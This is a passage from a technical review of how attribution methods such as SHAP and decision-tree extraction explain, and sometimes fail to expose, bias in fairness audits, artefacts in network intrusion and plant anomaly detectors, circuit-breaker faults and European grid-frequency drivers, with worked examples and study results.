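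The scores also would not have looked odd, because people would expect patients who cost a lot last year to have high predicted costs this year. By contrast, doctors could spot the asthma error in the pneumonia model because it contradicted what they knew about the disease.

Attribution can also explain differences between groups. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, part of SHAP's documentation, describes averaging each input's scores within each group and subtracting one group's average from the other's. The results add up to the difference between the groups' average outputs. For the health algorithm, that difference was small and favoured Black patients, so splitting it among the inputs would not have exposed the problem either.

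### Three sources of bias

Attribution is most useful when a model uses a protected attribute, such as race or age, directly. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a neural network on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. SHAP ranked age second among the inputs, which is a clear reason to ask whether the model should use it. In text, the protected attribute may be a word that names a group. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that some explanation methods, including occlusion, helped people detect racial bias in hate-speech classifiers, though the test used only 48 comments.

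A low score for race is weaker evidence about bias. In the census network, race had a SHAP importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for years of education. Yet the network predicted high incomes at very different rates for different racial groups, with a ratio of 0.564, where 1 would mean equal rates. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race affected the predictions through inputs correlated with it. Alternatively, the network may have accurately reproduced the unequal incomes of 1994. The ratio shows that the results were unequal, but finding the cause requires further investigation.

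The second source is a stand-in input, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected attribute. Attribution can show that the model uses the postcode, but not which protected attribute it stands in for.

The third source is the training data, which may have a biased label or an unrepresentative sample. Attribution hardly helps here. If a model has learned a distorted label perfectly, its attribution scores will be accurate for its distorted outputs. If a group has too few records, the model may make larger errors for its members, but the scores for those cases will still add up as they do for everyone else.

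Checking a label requires a second measurement, such as the blood tests in the hospital study. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a tool that compares candidate labels by how well a model can learn to predict them for each racial group. Someone must still think of the alternative labels and collect them. The tool's developers applied it to the three labels in the health-cost case and report that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased one.

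Even a model that people can read in full may have this problem. The City of Amsterdam built a system called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and told residents in a public register that the algorithm would make clear which data had led to each flag. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city corrected an ethnic bias it had found in early tests, but in a live pilot in 2023 the system was still biased and no more effective than caseworkers. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) adds that the remaining biases included one against women. The city abandoned the project.

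Smart Check was a GAM, like the later pneumonia model. According to Lighthouse Reports, its designers meant it to replicate the first screening that staff already did. Any bias in the staff's decisions could therefore have entered the model through the label, and it would have looked like an ordinary pattern in the model's curves.

### A worked example with a postcode

Suppose a water company can replace the pipes of 50 homes this year. It trains a model on residents' leak reports, using the age of the pipe and the postcode. Northern residents report more leaks, so the model learns this formula:

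score = 20 + 30 × (old pipe) + 20 × (northern postcode)

The company replaces pipes that score 60 or more, and only old pipes in the north do. There are two ethnic groups with 100 homes each. Group A has 80 homes in the north and 20 in the south, and group B has the reverse. Half the pipes in each group and each postcode are old. In reality, 60% of old pipes and 10% of new ones are about to fail, wherever they are.

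| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Old pipes | 50 | 50 |
| Pipes about to fail | 35 | 35 |
| Pipes the company replaces | 40 | 10 |
| Failing pipes the company replaces | 24 | 6 |

The two groups have the same need, but the company reaches 69% of the failing pipes in group A and 17% in group B.

The Shapley values for an old pipe in the south, measured from the average score of 45, are +15 for the pipe and −10 for the postcode. They are the same whichever group the household belongs to. SHAP's method for comparing groups is more informative. The average score is 51 for group A and 39 for group B, and the method attributes the whole 12-point gap to the postcode. An auditor who has data on ethnicity can therefore learn where the gap comes from, but not whether it is justified.

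Suppose instead that northern soil corrodes old pipes, so that 60% of the old pipes there are about to fail but only 10% of all other pipes are. The formula, the attributions and the 12-point gap would be the same, but the company would be replacing the pipes most likely to fail. Distinguishing the two situations requires records of actual failures, compared by group and postcode.

Deleting the postcode would fix this example, because pipe age is the only other input. In a real model, several inputs may together reveal the same information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls such combinations complex proxies, as opposed to simple ones such as a postcode. For single inputs but not combinations, it proposes a consistent way to measure how strongly an input stands in for a group, even a rare one, and a way to weaken that link without deleting the input.

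### Attribution in fairness audits

Recent work gives auditors several reasons not to rely on a ranking of inputs. Caraker and colleagues apply their impossibility theorem to audits for proxy inputs. If a postcode and a legitimate input such as income are strongly correlated and predict about equally well, chance largely decides which one a trained model uses more. An audit might rank the postcode third in one model and eighth after retraining, and its chance of flagging the postcode is close to one half.

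One recommendation is to train many models and average the results. This is a good way to find out what the data tend to produce, but the company uses only one of those models, and that one may depend heavily on the postcode. An auditor should therefore also change the postcode given to the model in use and see which decisions change.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) takes this approach with software that screens job applicants. It separates stand-ins for protected attributes from genuine qualifications, then alters the stand-ins and checks whether the decision changes. In its evaluation, the size of the attributions alone did not show which decisions bias had changed. The water example shows how this can happen. Every southern home has a postcode score of −10. Giving a southern home with an old pipe a northern postcode raises its total from 50 to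 70, and the company replaces the pipe. The same change raises the total for a southern home with a new pipe from 20 to 40, but the decision stays the same.

The test works only if someone has correctly identified which inputs distinguish members of a group. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) requires this background knowledge to come from outside the model. It also notes that a model may sometimes need to use the protected attribute, or a stand-in for it, to treat equivalent people equally. In the hospital's data, for instance, the same past spending implied worse health for a Black patient than for a white one.

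A developer can also build a model so that its explanations hide a discriminatory input. Auditors therefore cannot clear a model based on its explanations alone. They also need to run it on their own cases and examine its decisions and their outcomes by group. Explanations can be confusing even when nobody has manipulated them. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that SHAP may divide credit between a protected attribute and a correlated postcode in a way that is technically correct but obscures the source of the discrimination.

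### Complaints as a proxy for damage

Public services often use complaints to decide where to send repair crews, but complaints can misrepresent need much as medical costs do. After Hurricane Michael in 2018, officials in Tallahassee, Florida, could not see in real time which homes had lost power, so they often relied on the number of repair requests from each region. *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that outages lasted 34% longer in regions that sent ten requests or fewer. Poorer regions also tended to have longer outages (the correlation between income and duration was −0.61). According to the paper, residents of disadvantaged areas often did not know how to submit a request. The comparison does not adjust for the damage in each region, so uneven reporting may explain only part of the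 difference.

People set the order of repairs in Tallahassee, but a model trained to predict requests would have the same problem. Regions that had sent fewer requests also supplied fewer repair records, which made the training data uneven. For each repair, Jiang and colleagues predicted a range of times meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Standard methods did this less reliably for low-income regions, so the researchers calibrated the ranges separately for each income group. They then used the predictions to plan repairs while limiting the difference in outages between income groups. In a simulation, the average outage fell from 57.5 hours under the city's actual order to 45.8, and the inequality between groups halved. However, *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026) warns that a plan that restores a large total load can still leave some communities with much more of the burden.

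The clearest evidence about using complaints as a label comes from *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka et al., 2025), which combined 9.6 million reports from New York City residents with about a million inspection ratings of streets, parks, rodents, food businesses and consumer complaints. The study excluded inspections triggered by a report. A model trained only on reports predicted future reports fairly well, with a correlation of 0.54, but its estimates of actual conditions had a correlation of only 0.10 with the inspectors' ratings. Training on both kinds of data raised the correlation with ratings to 0.53 and lowered the correlation with future reports to 0.24. At the same inspection rating, neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported more problems. Attributions for the reports-only model could have explained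 accurately where people complain, but they would have misled a city that used them to choose which streets to repair.

Where a city has no independent inspections, duplicate reports can help measure under-reporting. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied reports of problems such as fallen street trees. The first report establishes that the problem exists. The researchers then count further reports until an inspector arrives or a fixed period ends, and divide by the time observed. If a neighbourhood sends 30 further reports over a combined 300 days, its rate is one every ten days, and a new problem there will go unreported for about ten days on average. For similar problems, downtown Manhattan had three times the reporting rate of Queens. New York's parks department has begun using the estimates to decide how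 it responds to reports.

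## Intrusion and fault alarms checked against known causes

The studies of hospital costs and city repairs needed a second measurement, such as blood tests or inspections, to show where the models went wrong. Research on alarms usually has such a record already, because researchers test detectors by staging incidents and logging what they did. They know which traffic was an attack, which sensor gave false readings or which spring they loosened. If an attribution traces an alarm to a particular sensor, anyone can check that against the log. Attributions for a demand forecast can't be checked this way, because nobody knows how many megawatts the heat contributed.

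However, a detector may learn how the researchers staged an attack instead of what attacks of that kind have in common, much as the pneumonia detectors learned to recognise hospitals. This happened with several network intrusion detectors.

### Copying a detector into a decision tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced Trustee, a tool that copies a trained model into a decision tree small enough to read. SHAP and LIME explain one decision at a time, whereas the tree describes how the model handles most of a dataset. Trustee builds it in four steps:

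1. Run the model on its training data and record its answers, right or wrong.
2. Train a tree on a random sample of these answers, find the cases where the tree and the model disagree, and add them to the data again with the model's answers. Repeat this about 50 times and keep the tree that agrees with the model most often.
3. Cut that tree back to the few branches that handle the most cases.
4. Do all of this about ten times and output the tree that agrees best with the others.

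The last step guards against flukes. In 50 single runs on one detector, most trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the others only about 80% of the time.

A network engineer then reads the tree and looks for three warning signs. The tree may classify nearly every case using only a few inputs, which suggests a shortcut, although it can also mean that the problem is easy. The model may stay just as accurate after someone removes its most important inputs and retrains it, which suggests that the data contain many misleading correlations. Finally, the inputs may have values that would not occur in real traffic.

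### Artefacts behind near-perfect scores

One published neural network distinguished traffic sent through a VPN, an encrypted private connection, from other traffic. Its developers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee produced a decision tree that matched all the network's decisions on the test data using only three questions, each about a single byte near the start of a recording. All the non-VPN recordings contained a header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same position held different information in the two classes. This difference came from how people had saved the files, not from the use of a VPN.

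Jacobs and colleagues then altered the bytes in the test recordings and ran the network again. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

| Bytes altered, out of 784 | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| The three bytes in the tree | 0.955 |
| A block of 32 near the start | 0.856 |
| The first 64 | 0.734 |
| The first 128 | 0.398 |

With the first 128 bytes altered, the network did about as well as random guessing. According to the tree, changing the three bytes in the second row should have made the network misclassify all the VPN traffic, but its score did not change because it could use other artefacts. Rudin's objection that an explanation can match a model's outputs while using different inputs therefore applies even when the match is perfect. The tree correctly showed that the dataset was faulty, but only the alterations showed how much the network depended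 on those faults.

Two more detectors used CIC-IDS-2017, a popular public dataset in which researchers staged 13 kinds of attack on a test network. The first was a random forest that used 78 measurements of each connection, such as its duration and packet sizes. Several groups had reported precision and recall above 99% on these data. The tree showed that the forest could identify every example of one attack from a single measurement of the server's replies. A second measurement, of timing, worked almost as well, but only because of an incidental choice the dataset's creators had made when they ran the attack. When Jacobs and colleagues recorded 1,000 new examples with the same attack tool, changing only that choice, the forest recognised none of them.

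The other detector used 4,480 inputs, each a single bit from the packet headers, and had an F1 score of 0.999. It relied heavily on a counter whose value depends partly on the sending computer's operating system. In the staged data, the attacks came from computers outside the network and the harmless traffic from computers inside it, so the counter's value indicated which traffic was an attack.

The researchers removed the bits for this counter and retrained the model, then did the same with other important inputs until only the bits of one header field remained. The retrained model still scored 0.990. But the original model averaged only 0.282 on about 4,000 connections captured on a university campus, and it missed every denial-of-service attempt. The campus labels came from a conventional rule-based detector, but its mistakes could hardly explain such a large drop.

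If engineers delete an input that looks like an artefact and retrain on the same recordings, the model may rely on another one and score about as well as before. Its score can collapse if they instead change the recordings or collect new ones elsewhere. A utility that tries only the first method may therefore conclude that its detector is sound when it still relies on artefacts.

A fourth model, an anomaly detector tested on a staged botnet attack, responded mainly to traffic volume. The attack produced about six times as many packets per second as normal operation. On versions of the recording where this difference was less exaggerated, the anomaly scores fell into the range for harmless traffic.

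Jacobs and colleagues could examine only models whose code and data were public, so their cases do not show how common such faults are. They also stress that Trustee can prove a model untrustworthy but cannot prove one trustworthy. Someone who understands network traffic must still judge the tree, as doctors had to judge the pneumonia model's curves.

### A SHAP explanation on the same data

Haque, Rahman and colleagues also used CIC-IDS-2017 in *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment for Intelligent Governance* (2024, circulated as a preprint in 2026). They propose an intrusion detector for US critical infrastructure and argue that SHAP makes its predictions "legible, auditable, and defensible". In their example, SHAP attributes an alarm to a high data rate, large packets and traffic to the standard port for web pages.

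The paper gives less support for trust than this suggests. It describes four models and says the team computed SHAP values for one, XGBoost, but it prints no SHAP ranking. The accuracy figures are for a fifth model, a support vector machine, which made 11 errors on 4,500 connections. Those connections came from the same recordings as the training data, so the test would not have exposed a model that relied on an artefact of the recordings.

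All three inputs in the example could be artefacts. The port shows which service the dataset's creators chose to attack. In the tree that Trustee extracted from the random forest, port numbers also separated two kinds of password-guessing attack, which Jacobs and colleagues call a likely shortcut. Packet size may reflect the particular attack software. The data rate is the most plausible sign of a real attack, since flooding a server takes a lot of traffic, but the botnet recordings show how much staging can exaggerate it. SHAP scores cannot show whether these inputs are artefacts. Testing that would require recording similar attacks on other services with other software. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that newer attacks may not show such extreme values.

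A study of power-grid alarms made a better attempt to rule out reliance on inputs that might reveal the answer. In *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning*, Alihodžić, Tuba and Tuba (2026) trained classifiers to tell cyber-attacks from natural events such as short circuits. They compared three sets of inputs: all available data, only the data from measuring devices on the grid, and the same device data without the status flags of protective relays. The comparison shows whether a classifier needs such inputs, here the logs and relay flags, or can work from electrical quantities alone.

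With 112 electrical measurements, the best classifier had an average F1 score of 0.912. A search algorithm then cut the inputs to about 27, and the score rose slightly to 0.921. In network traffic, Jacobs and colleagues would be suspicious of so much redundancy. On a power grid, physical laws can explain it, because they link the voltages and currents on connected lines. But the training and test data came from the same collection of staged events, so an artefact in the electrical measurements could have gone undetected in all three comparisons.

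### Finding the manipulated part of a plant

Other detectors monitor the physical process instead of the network. They read a plant's sensors, which measure quantities such as water level, and its actuators, the pumps and valves that change those quantities. A typical detector predicts the next value of every component from recent readings and compares the predictions with the actual values. It raises an alarm if the squared error, averaged over all components, exceeds a threshold. Operators then know that something is wrong but not where in the plant the problem is.

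Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested whether attribution could tell them. They used 156 manipulations of single components, counting each component separately when an attack involved several:

- 43 from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed in Singapore
- 24 from WADI, a water-distribution testbed there
- 89 that they created in a simulated chemical plant

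The simplest way to explain an alarm is to rank components by prediction error. An earlier team checked ten of the 32 attacks in SWaT and found the right component for eight of them by looking at the few largest errors. Fung and colleagues tested the method with five detectors, on all the manipulations that each one detected.

| Detector | Manipulations caught | Right component ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
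|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU network | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM network | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% |

The first two are statistical methods that model each component separately. They caught the most manipulations but were the worst at locating them, probably because they cannot account for how one component affects another. The other three are neural networks that predict all the components together.

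The researchers also adapted eight attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, to the neural networks. On a preliminary benchmark, the best were plain gradients, SHAP and LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security data. But when the researchers computed attributions at the moment of the alarm, all three methods did worse than the simple list of errors for every network.

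### Why the largest error may be a symptom

A disturbance in one part of a plant spreads to other parts. Suppose a tank's level sensor begins to read slightly too high. The controller slows the pump that fills the tank, so the tank drains, less water flows to the next stage, and the pressure there drops. The next table gives invented prediction errors for this example, in units of each component's normal variation. The detector raises an alarm when the sum of the squared errors exceeds 20.

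| Time since the false reading began | Level sensor | Flow | Pressure | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 60 seconds | 2 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| 120 seconds | 1 | 3 | 4 | 26 (alarm) |

When the alarm sounds, the pressure has the largest error and the faulty level sensor has the smallest. The sensor's error has shrunk because the detector predicts from recent readings, which now include the false ones. The sensor had the largest error only at the beginning, when the total error was too small to trigger an alarm.

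Ranking the pressure first correctly explains the alarm, since the pressure contributed 16 of the 26 points. But it wrongly answers the operator's question about where the trouble began, and an engineer sent to check the pressure gauge would find it working perfectly.

One of the SWaT attacks followed this pattern. The error from the manipulated chemical sensor was not enough to trigger an alarm by itself. The plant reacted by shutting down one treatment stage, and other readings then moved away from their predicted values. The detector raised the alarm more than 100 seconds after the manipulation began.

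### Choosing the moment to explain an alarm

Early alarms are also hard to attribute to the manipulated inputs. The neural networks look at the previous 50 readings. If one raises an alarm five seconds after a manipulation begins, nearly all of those readings are still normal, so they contain little evidence of the manipulation for an attribution method to use. About half of the convolutional network's detections came within the first 50 seconds.

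Fung and colleagues therefore recomputed the attributions on the 50 readings that started when the manipulation did. They measured each method by the average position of the right component as a fraction of the whole list. A score of 0.1 means that it was, on average, a tenth of the way down, and guessing would give about 0.5. These are the results for the convolutional network:

| | Prediction error | Gradient | SHAP | LEMNA |
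|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the moment of the alarm | 0.187 | 0.257 | 0.224 | 0.246 |
| On the first 50 readings of the manipulation | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.167 | 0.112 |
| The same, for manipulations the detector missed | 0.334 | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.106 |

With the better timing, LEMNA became the best method for all three networks. Operators cannot copy this approach because they do not know when a manipulation began, but they can wait before explaining an alarm. When the researchers kept the usual timing and left out alarms from the first 50 seconds, LEMNA's score for this network improved from 0.246 to 0.101.

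The evidence that late alarms mislead is more mixed. SHAP and plain gradients did worse on alarms that came after 100 seconds than on those between 50 and 100 seconds, as expected if symptoms had spread. LEMNA's results hardly changed, and the list of prediction errors did worse with only one of the three networks. Each network had only about ten alarms between 50 and 100 seconds, and manipulations that take longer to detect probably differ in other ways too. A spreading disturbance can certainly cause the wrong component to rank first, but these figures do not show how often this happens.

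In the last row of the table, LEMNA located manipulations about as well when the detector had missed them as when it had caught them, whereas the list of errors was much less reliable. Investigators who learn of an incident later could therefore also run attributions on the plant's stored data, choosing the time period themselves and taking as long as they need.

### Combining methods

The methods also have different weaknesses. In the list ranked by prediction error, the right component was about 15% of the way down on average when a sensor was manipulated, and more than 30% of the way down when an actuator was. The attribution methods did best on actuators with a continuous range of settings, placing the right one in the top 6% on average, but did poorly on those that are either on or off. Fung and colleagues think they did poorly on these because they treat a valve's two states as points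 on a continuous scale.

The researchers therefore put the prediction errors, gradient scores and LEMNA scores on a common scale and averaged them, giving the gradient and LEMNA scores more weight for actuators. The average beat every individual method, even when the start of the manipulation was unknown. It worked best between 25 and 50 seconds after the alarm, which may be too late for an operator who has to act quickly.

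The team asked seven people who work with industrial control systems, most of them in security or engineering, to rate the usefulness of hypothetical lists of components from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of ten components that omitted the right one 40% of the time scored 1.57, and one that omitted it 20% of the time scored 2.86. The first rate is roughly that of prediction errors for the LSTM network on SWaT, and the second is close to the best combined result. A list of 20 components that omitted the right one 10% of the time scored 3.14. But a list of all 34 components, which could never omit the right one, scored only 2.43. Seven people are too few for precise conclusions, but they seemed willing to check a fairly long list if it rarely left out the cause.

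### Faults in a circuit breaker

Mechanical faults are another good test because engineers can damage a machine deliberately and know what they did. Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, worked with one breaker in a laboratory. A circuit breaker disconnects part of the grid during a fault. Utilities often replace breakers after several decades even though many still work, so a way to judge their condition without disconnecting them would save money.

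The researchers attached three vibration sensors to the breaker, placed a microphone a metre away, and recorded 340 openings. For some openings they tightened or loosened the spring by 10%, for others they thinned the oil in the damper that slows the mechanism, and for others they combined a loose spring with thin oil. No current flowed through the breaker during the tests.

Real breakers rarely have records of past faults, so the method trains only on healthy recordings. A neural network learns to reproduce them, and any recording it reproduces badly counts as faulty. This caught 98.2% of the faulty openings. A clustering program then sorts the recordings into groups without using fault labels. With five groups, it placed all but 14 of the 340 recordings with others of the same type. Most of the errors were mix-ups between a loose spring alone and a loose spring with thin oil.

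The researchers then trained a classifier to reproduce the groups and applied integrated gradients, an attribution method, with the average healthy recording as the baseline. They reduced the result to a grid of five time intervals and four frequency bands, which shows an engineer when and at what pitch a recording's differences from the baseline matter for its group. The grids for the two loose-spring conditions looked alike. The grid for thin oil highlighted high frequencies between 100 and 300 milliseconds, around the time of an extra vibration.

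Hsu and colleagues checked the attributions by deleting the highest-scoring parts of each recording, which changed the classifier's output more than deleting random parts did. This confirms that the scores reflect what the classifier uses, but not that an engineer could identify the faulty part from the grid. The researchers knew the right answers and could have asked engineers to try. They also produced a much simpler picture by subtracting a healthy recording from a faulty one, but did not measure whether the attribution helped more than this picture did.

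The clusters may partly reflect when the researchers made the recordings. The healthy openings formed two subgroups that matched two sessions on different days, perhaps because of temperature or gas pressure. The team recorded each condition in blocks, so some of the difference between faults could come from differences between sessions. The researchers argue that faults changed the recordings far more than the date did. Repeating each fault on several days would test this, and repeating it on other breakers would show whether the method works on them too, which they leave to future work.

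### Using the connections between components

Knowing a plant's layout should help to trace symptoms that spread along pipes and control signals. *From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural attribution method that starts from a map of which components depend on each other. It gives every possible state of the plant a number called energy, a term borrowed from physics, which is low for normal combinations of readings and high for conflicting ones. A component's basic score is how steeply the energy changes with its value, or, for an on/off component, how much the energy changes when it switches. Further scores average over many states of the rest of the plant and measure interactions between neighbours.

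To see what the map contributes, suppose components A, B and C are connected in a row and neighbours should have equal readings on a common scale. One possible energy is (A − B)² + (B − C)².

| Readings (A, B, C) | Energy | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 0 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 0, 3, 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the first row, B differs from both neighbours and gets the highest score. In the second row, the disturbance has spread from B to C, so B and C now match, and A and B tie. The scores would be the same if B and C were right and A had failed, because the map has no arrows to show which component influences which. Evangelatos and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the direction of cause and effect must come from knowledge of the control system and the order of events.

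They tested the method only on SWaT and compared it only with GNNExplainer, which explains neural networks that work on graphs. As they included more of the plant's variables, the new method's top-ranked component went from rarely correct to always correct, while GNNExplainer's was almost never correct. But on a measure of the whole ranking, both methods got worse with more variables, though the new one stayed ahead.

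The test may also be easier than finding a root cause. In one place the paper describes the correct answers as the injected causes, but in another as the components that SWaT's records list as affected. If the answers include affected components, a method can score well by identifying symptoms rather than causes. GNNExplainer is also a weak baseline, since it explains a trained network's output and was not designed to find faults in a plant. Comparing the method with plain prediction errors and LEMNA on the 156 manipulations from the earlier benchmark would be more informative.

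The energy scores come from a model of the plant rather than from the detector that raised the alarm, so they may help an operator locate a fault but cannot show that the detector has learned an artefact. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a project with Carnegie Mellon University, instead builds the plant's structure into the detector. Its model learns relationships only along existing physical connections and, according to the project, detects anomalies about as well as leading alternatives with fewer parameters. The restriction rules out some spurious links between distant components, but the detector can still learn patterns specific to how one set of incidents was staged.

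## Explaining electricity grid frequency: when inputs move together

Researchers who stage a cyber-attack or loosen a breaker's spring know what caused the alarm. Nobody has a similar record of what causes the everyday changes in an electricity grid's frequency. Demand, sunshine, prices and the output of most power stations all vary with the time of day, so an attribution method has to divide credit among inputs that change together.

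Europe's alternating current completes 50 cycles a second, a frequency of 50 hertz. The frequency rises when power stations supply more than consumers use, and falls when they supply less. In continental Europe, a deviation of more than 200 millihertz (mHz) can lead to customers being disconnected. In January 2019, a regular deviation combined with a measurement failure and brought the grid close to that limit.

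Grid frequency deviates regularly because demand changes smoothly while companies trade electricity in blocks of time. Lehner and Glau, in *Impact of high PV and battery storage penetration and electricity market rules*, give this explanation on behalf of two German grid operators. Suppose demand climbs from 300 to 310 gigawatts (GW) during an hour, and power stations have sold a constant 305 GW. They produce 5 GW too much at the start of the hour and 5 GW too little at the end. When they raise output for the next block, the frequency jumps.

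### What drives frequency in three European grids

In *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI*, Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut (2021) used SHAP to look for other influences on grid frequency. They trained boosted trees on hourly public data from 2015 to 2019 for continental Europe, the Nordic area and Great Britain, each of which has its own frequency. The dataset had 66 inputs, with 50 to 64 available in each area. The inputs included demand, prices, the output of each type of power station, forecast errors, and ramps (changes from one hour to the next).

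The models predicted four measures for each hour:

- how fast the frequency changed around the start of the hour
- the largest deviation within the hour
- the mean squared deviation, which indicates how hard the grid's reserves had to work
- the sum of the deviations, which reveals a lasting surplus or shortage of power

Accuracy was highest in continental Europe, where the best model explained about 70% of the variation (R² of 0.7), and lowest in Great Britain. Kruse and colleagues also compared the trees with a simple forecast that uses the average for each hour of the day. The trees' R² was up to 3.2 times as high in continental Europe, 6.9 times in the Nordic area and 14.7 times in Great Britain. The British ratio is so large mainly because deviations there hardly follow a daily pattern, so the simple forecast explains very little of the variation. The researchers drew the training and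 test hours at random from the same five years, so these figures do not measure how well the models would predict a later year.

The inputs with the highest scores differed between areas. In continental Europe, demand ramps mattered most for the largest deviation and for the work of the reserves, which fits the block-trading explanation. In the Nordic area, forecast errors had the highest scores. In Great Britain, many inputs had similar scores for the largest deviation, with wind power and errors in solar forecasts among the highest.

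Inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to slow any change in frequency, had a negligible average score everywhere, but it affected the British predictions in the rare hours when few such generators were running. An operator who used average scores to decide what to monitor could overlook an input that matters only in dangerous conditions.

Kruse and colleagues compared the scores with how quickly each type of power station can change its output. Increases from fast stations generally went with upward jumps in frequency, and increases from slow ones with downward jumps. British gas plants were the exception. They are fast, but their increases went with downward jumps. The researchers attribute this to gas plants supplying most of Britain's balancing reserve, which means they increase output because the frequency has fallen. An operator who took the score as a causal effect might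 turn gas plants down to raise the frequency, which would make the shortage worse.

In the raw data for continental Europe, increases in nuclear output went with upward jumps in frequency, but the SHAP scores for nuclear output had the opposite sign. The raw correlation probably reflects rising demand, which tends to accompany both rising nuclear output and upward jumps. The negative SHAP score is consistent with nuclear plants being slow to change their output. But the model can separate the effects of nuclear output and demand only by using hours in which the two moved differently, and it may have few of those.

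Hourly data do not fully show the order of events, and the researchers wrote that the associations they found with their model only suggest causal relationships, which must be validated with domain knowledge or further experiments.

### From scores to a better physical model

In *Exploring deterministic frequency deviations with explainable AI* (2021), the same three researchers used SHAP to improve a physical formula. The usual formula for the jump at the start of each hour in continental Europe is

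jump = a × (change in demand)

where a is a constant fitted to the data. Its R² was only 0.37, and for 5 of the 24 hours it predicted an average jump in the wrong direction. Between 9 and 11 a.m., for example, demand is still rising but the frequency usually jumps down.

The boosted trees had an R² of 0.73, and SHAP attributed the morning error mainly to pumped hydro plants, which generate by releasing stored water. As the sun climbs, solar output rises smoothly, and the hydro plants step down on the hour to make room for it. The researchers therefore subtracted solar power from the formula:

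jump = a × (change in demand − change in solar output) + b

This raised R² to 0.63 and corrected the direction of the jumps through the day. Much of the gain came from the constant b, which represents a general tendency towards downward jumps that the researchers could not explain. Adding only b to the original formula raised R² to 0.52, although the predicted jumps had the wrong sign in as many hours as before.

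This is a good use of attribution because the engineers used the scores to decide where to look, supplied a mechanism, and tested the resulting formula on hours they had not used to fit it. In related work, *Secondary control activation analysed and predicted with explainable AI* (2021) applies explainable models to the reserves that correct deviations, and *Revealing interactions between HVDC cross-area flows and frequency stability with explainable AI* (2022) applies them to power flows between areas.

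### Inputs that stand in for something else

The second model also used the hour of the day as an input. The hour strongly affected the model's output only at 10 p.m., when the frequency tends to drop. Wind farms in Germany shut down at that time to limit noise and protect bats, and none of the other inputs included this rule. The model therefore used the hour as a proxy for the shutdowns, although the hour itself has no effect on the grid.

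The day-ahead price may play a similar role in Great Britain. In the first study, the predicted work of the reserves rose almost linearly with the price. Both are high during the day and low at night. Prices affect which power stations run, so they may influence frequency somewhat, but they also indicate which hours are busy.

Southam and colleagues found an even less specific stand-in when they explained their wind-power forecasts. The latest power reading was the most important input for forecasts up to about seven hours ahead, and the site's identification number was the most important beyond that. They interpret the number as a summary of terrain, local climate and turbine set-up. Its high score does not show which of these matters, so it gives an engineer little help in improving a poor site.

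The standard software could not score the site number, because GradientSHAP relies on slopes and a model has no slope with respect to an identification code. Southam and colleagues modified the calculation to include it. Without this change, the software would have shown a score of zero for one of the two most important inputs.

### Two ways to fill in missing inputs

Because the grid's inputs move together, the conditional and marginal rules for filling in switched-off inputs can give the same input very different scores. A simple example is a model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. In the records, the two inputs are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. In the case to explain, both are 1. The model's output is then 1 and its average output is 1/2, so the scores must add up to the difference, 1/2.

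The conditional rule, which uses only matching records, gives conditional Shapley values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here E means the average, and S is again the set of known inputs. The marginal rule, which uses all the records, gives marginal Shapley values, also called interventional ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

| Known inputs | Conditional v(S) | Interventional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
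| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. Under the conditional rule, if x₂ is 1, then x₁ must also be 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Under the interventional rule, x₁ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Each score is the average over both orders. With the conditional rule, whichever input comes first gets 1/2 and the other gets 0, so each scores 1/4. With the interventional rule, x₁ gets 1/2 in both orders and x₂ gets 0.

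### The dispute over which version is right

The example comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which argues for the interventional version. It argues that an explanation should show how the output changes when someone changes the numbers fed into the model. Changing x₂ has no effect on the output, so its score should be zero. The paper therefore rejects the conditional definition in the original SHAP paper, but defends the approximation used in the SHAP software.

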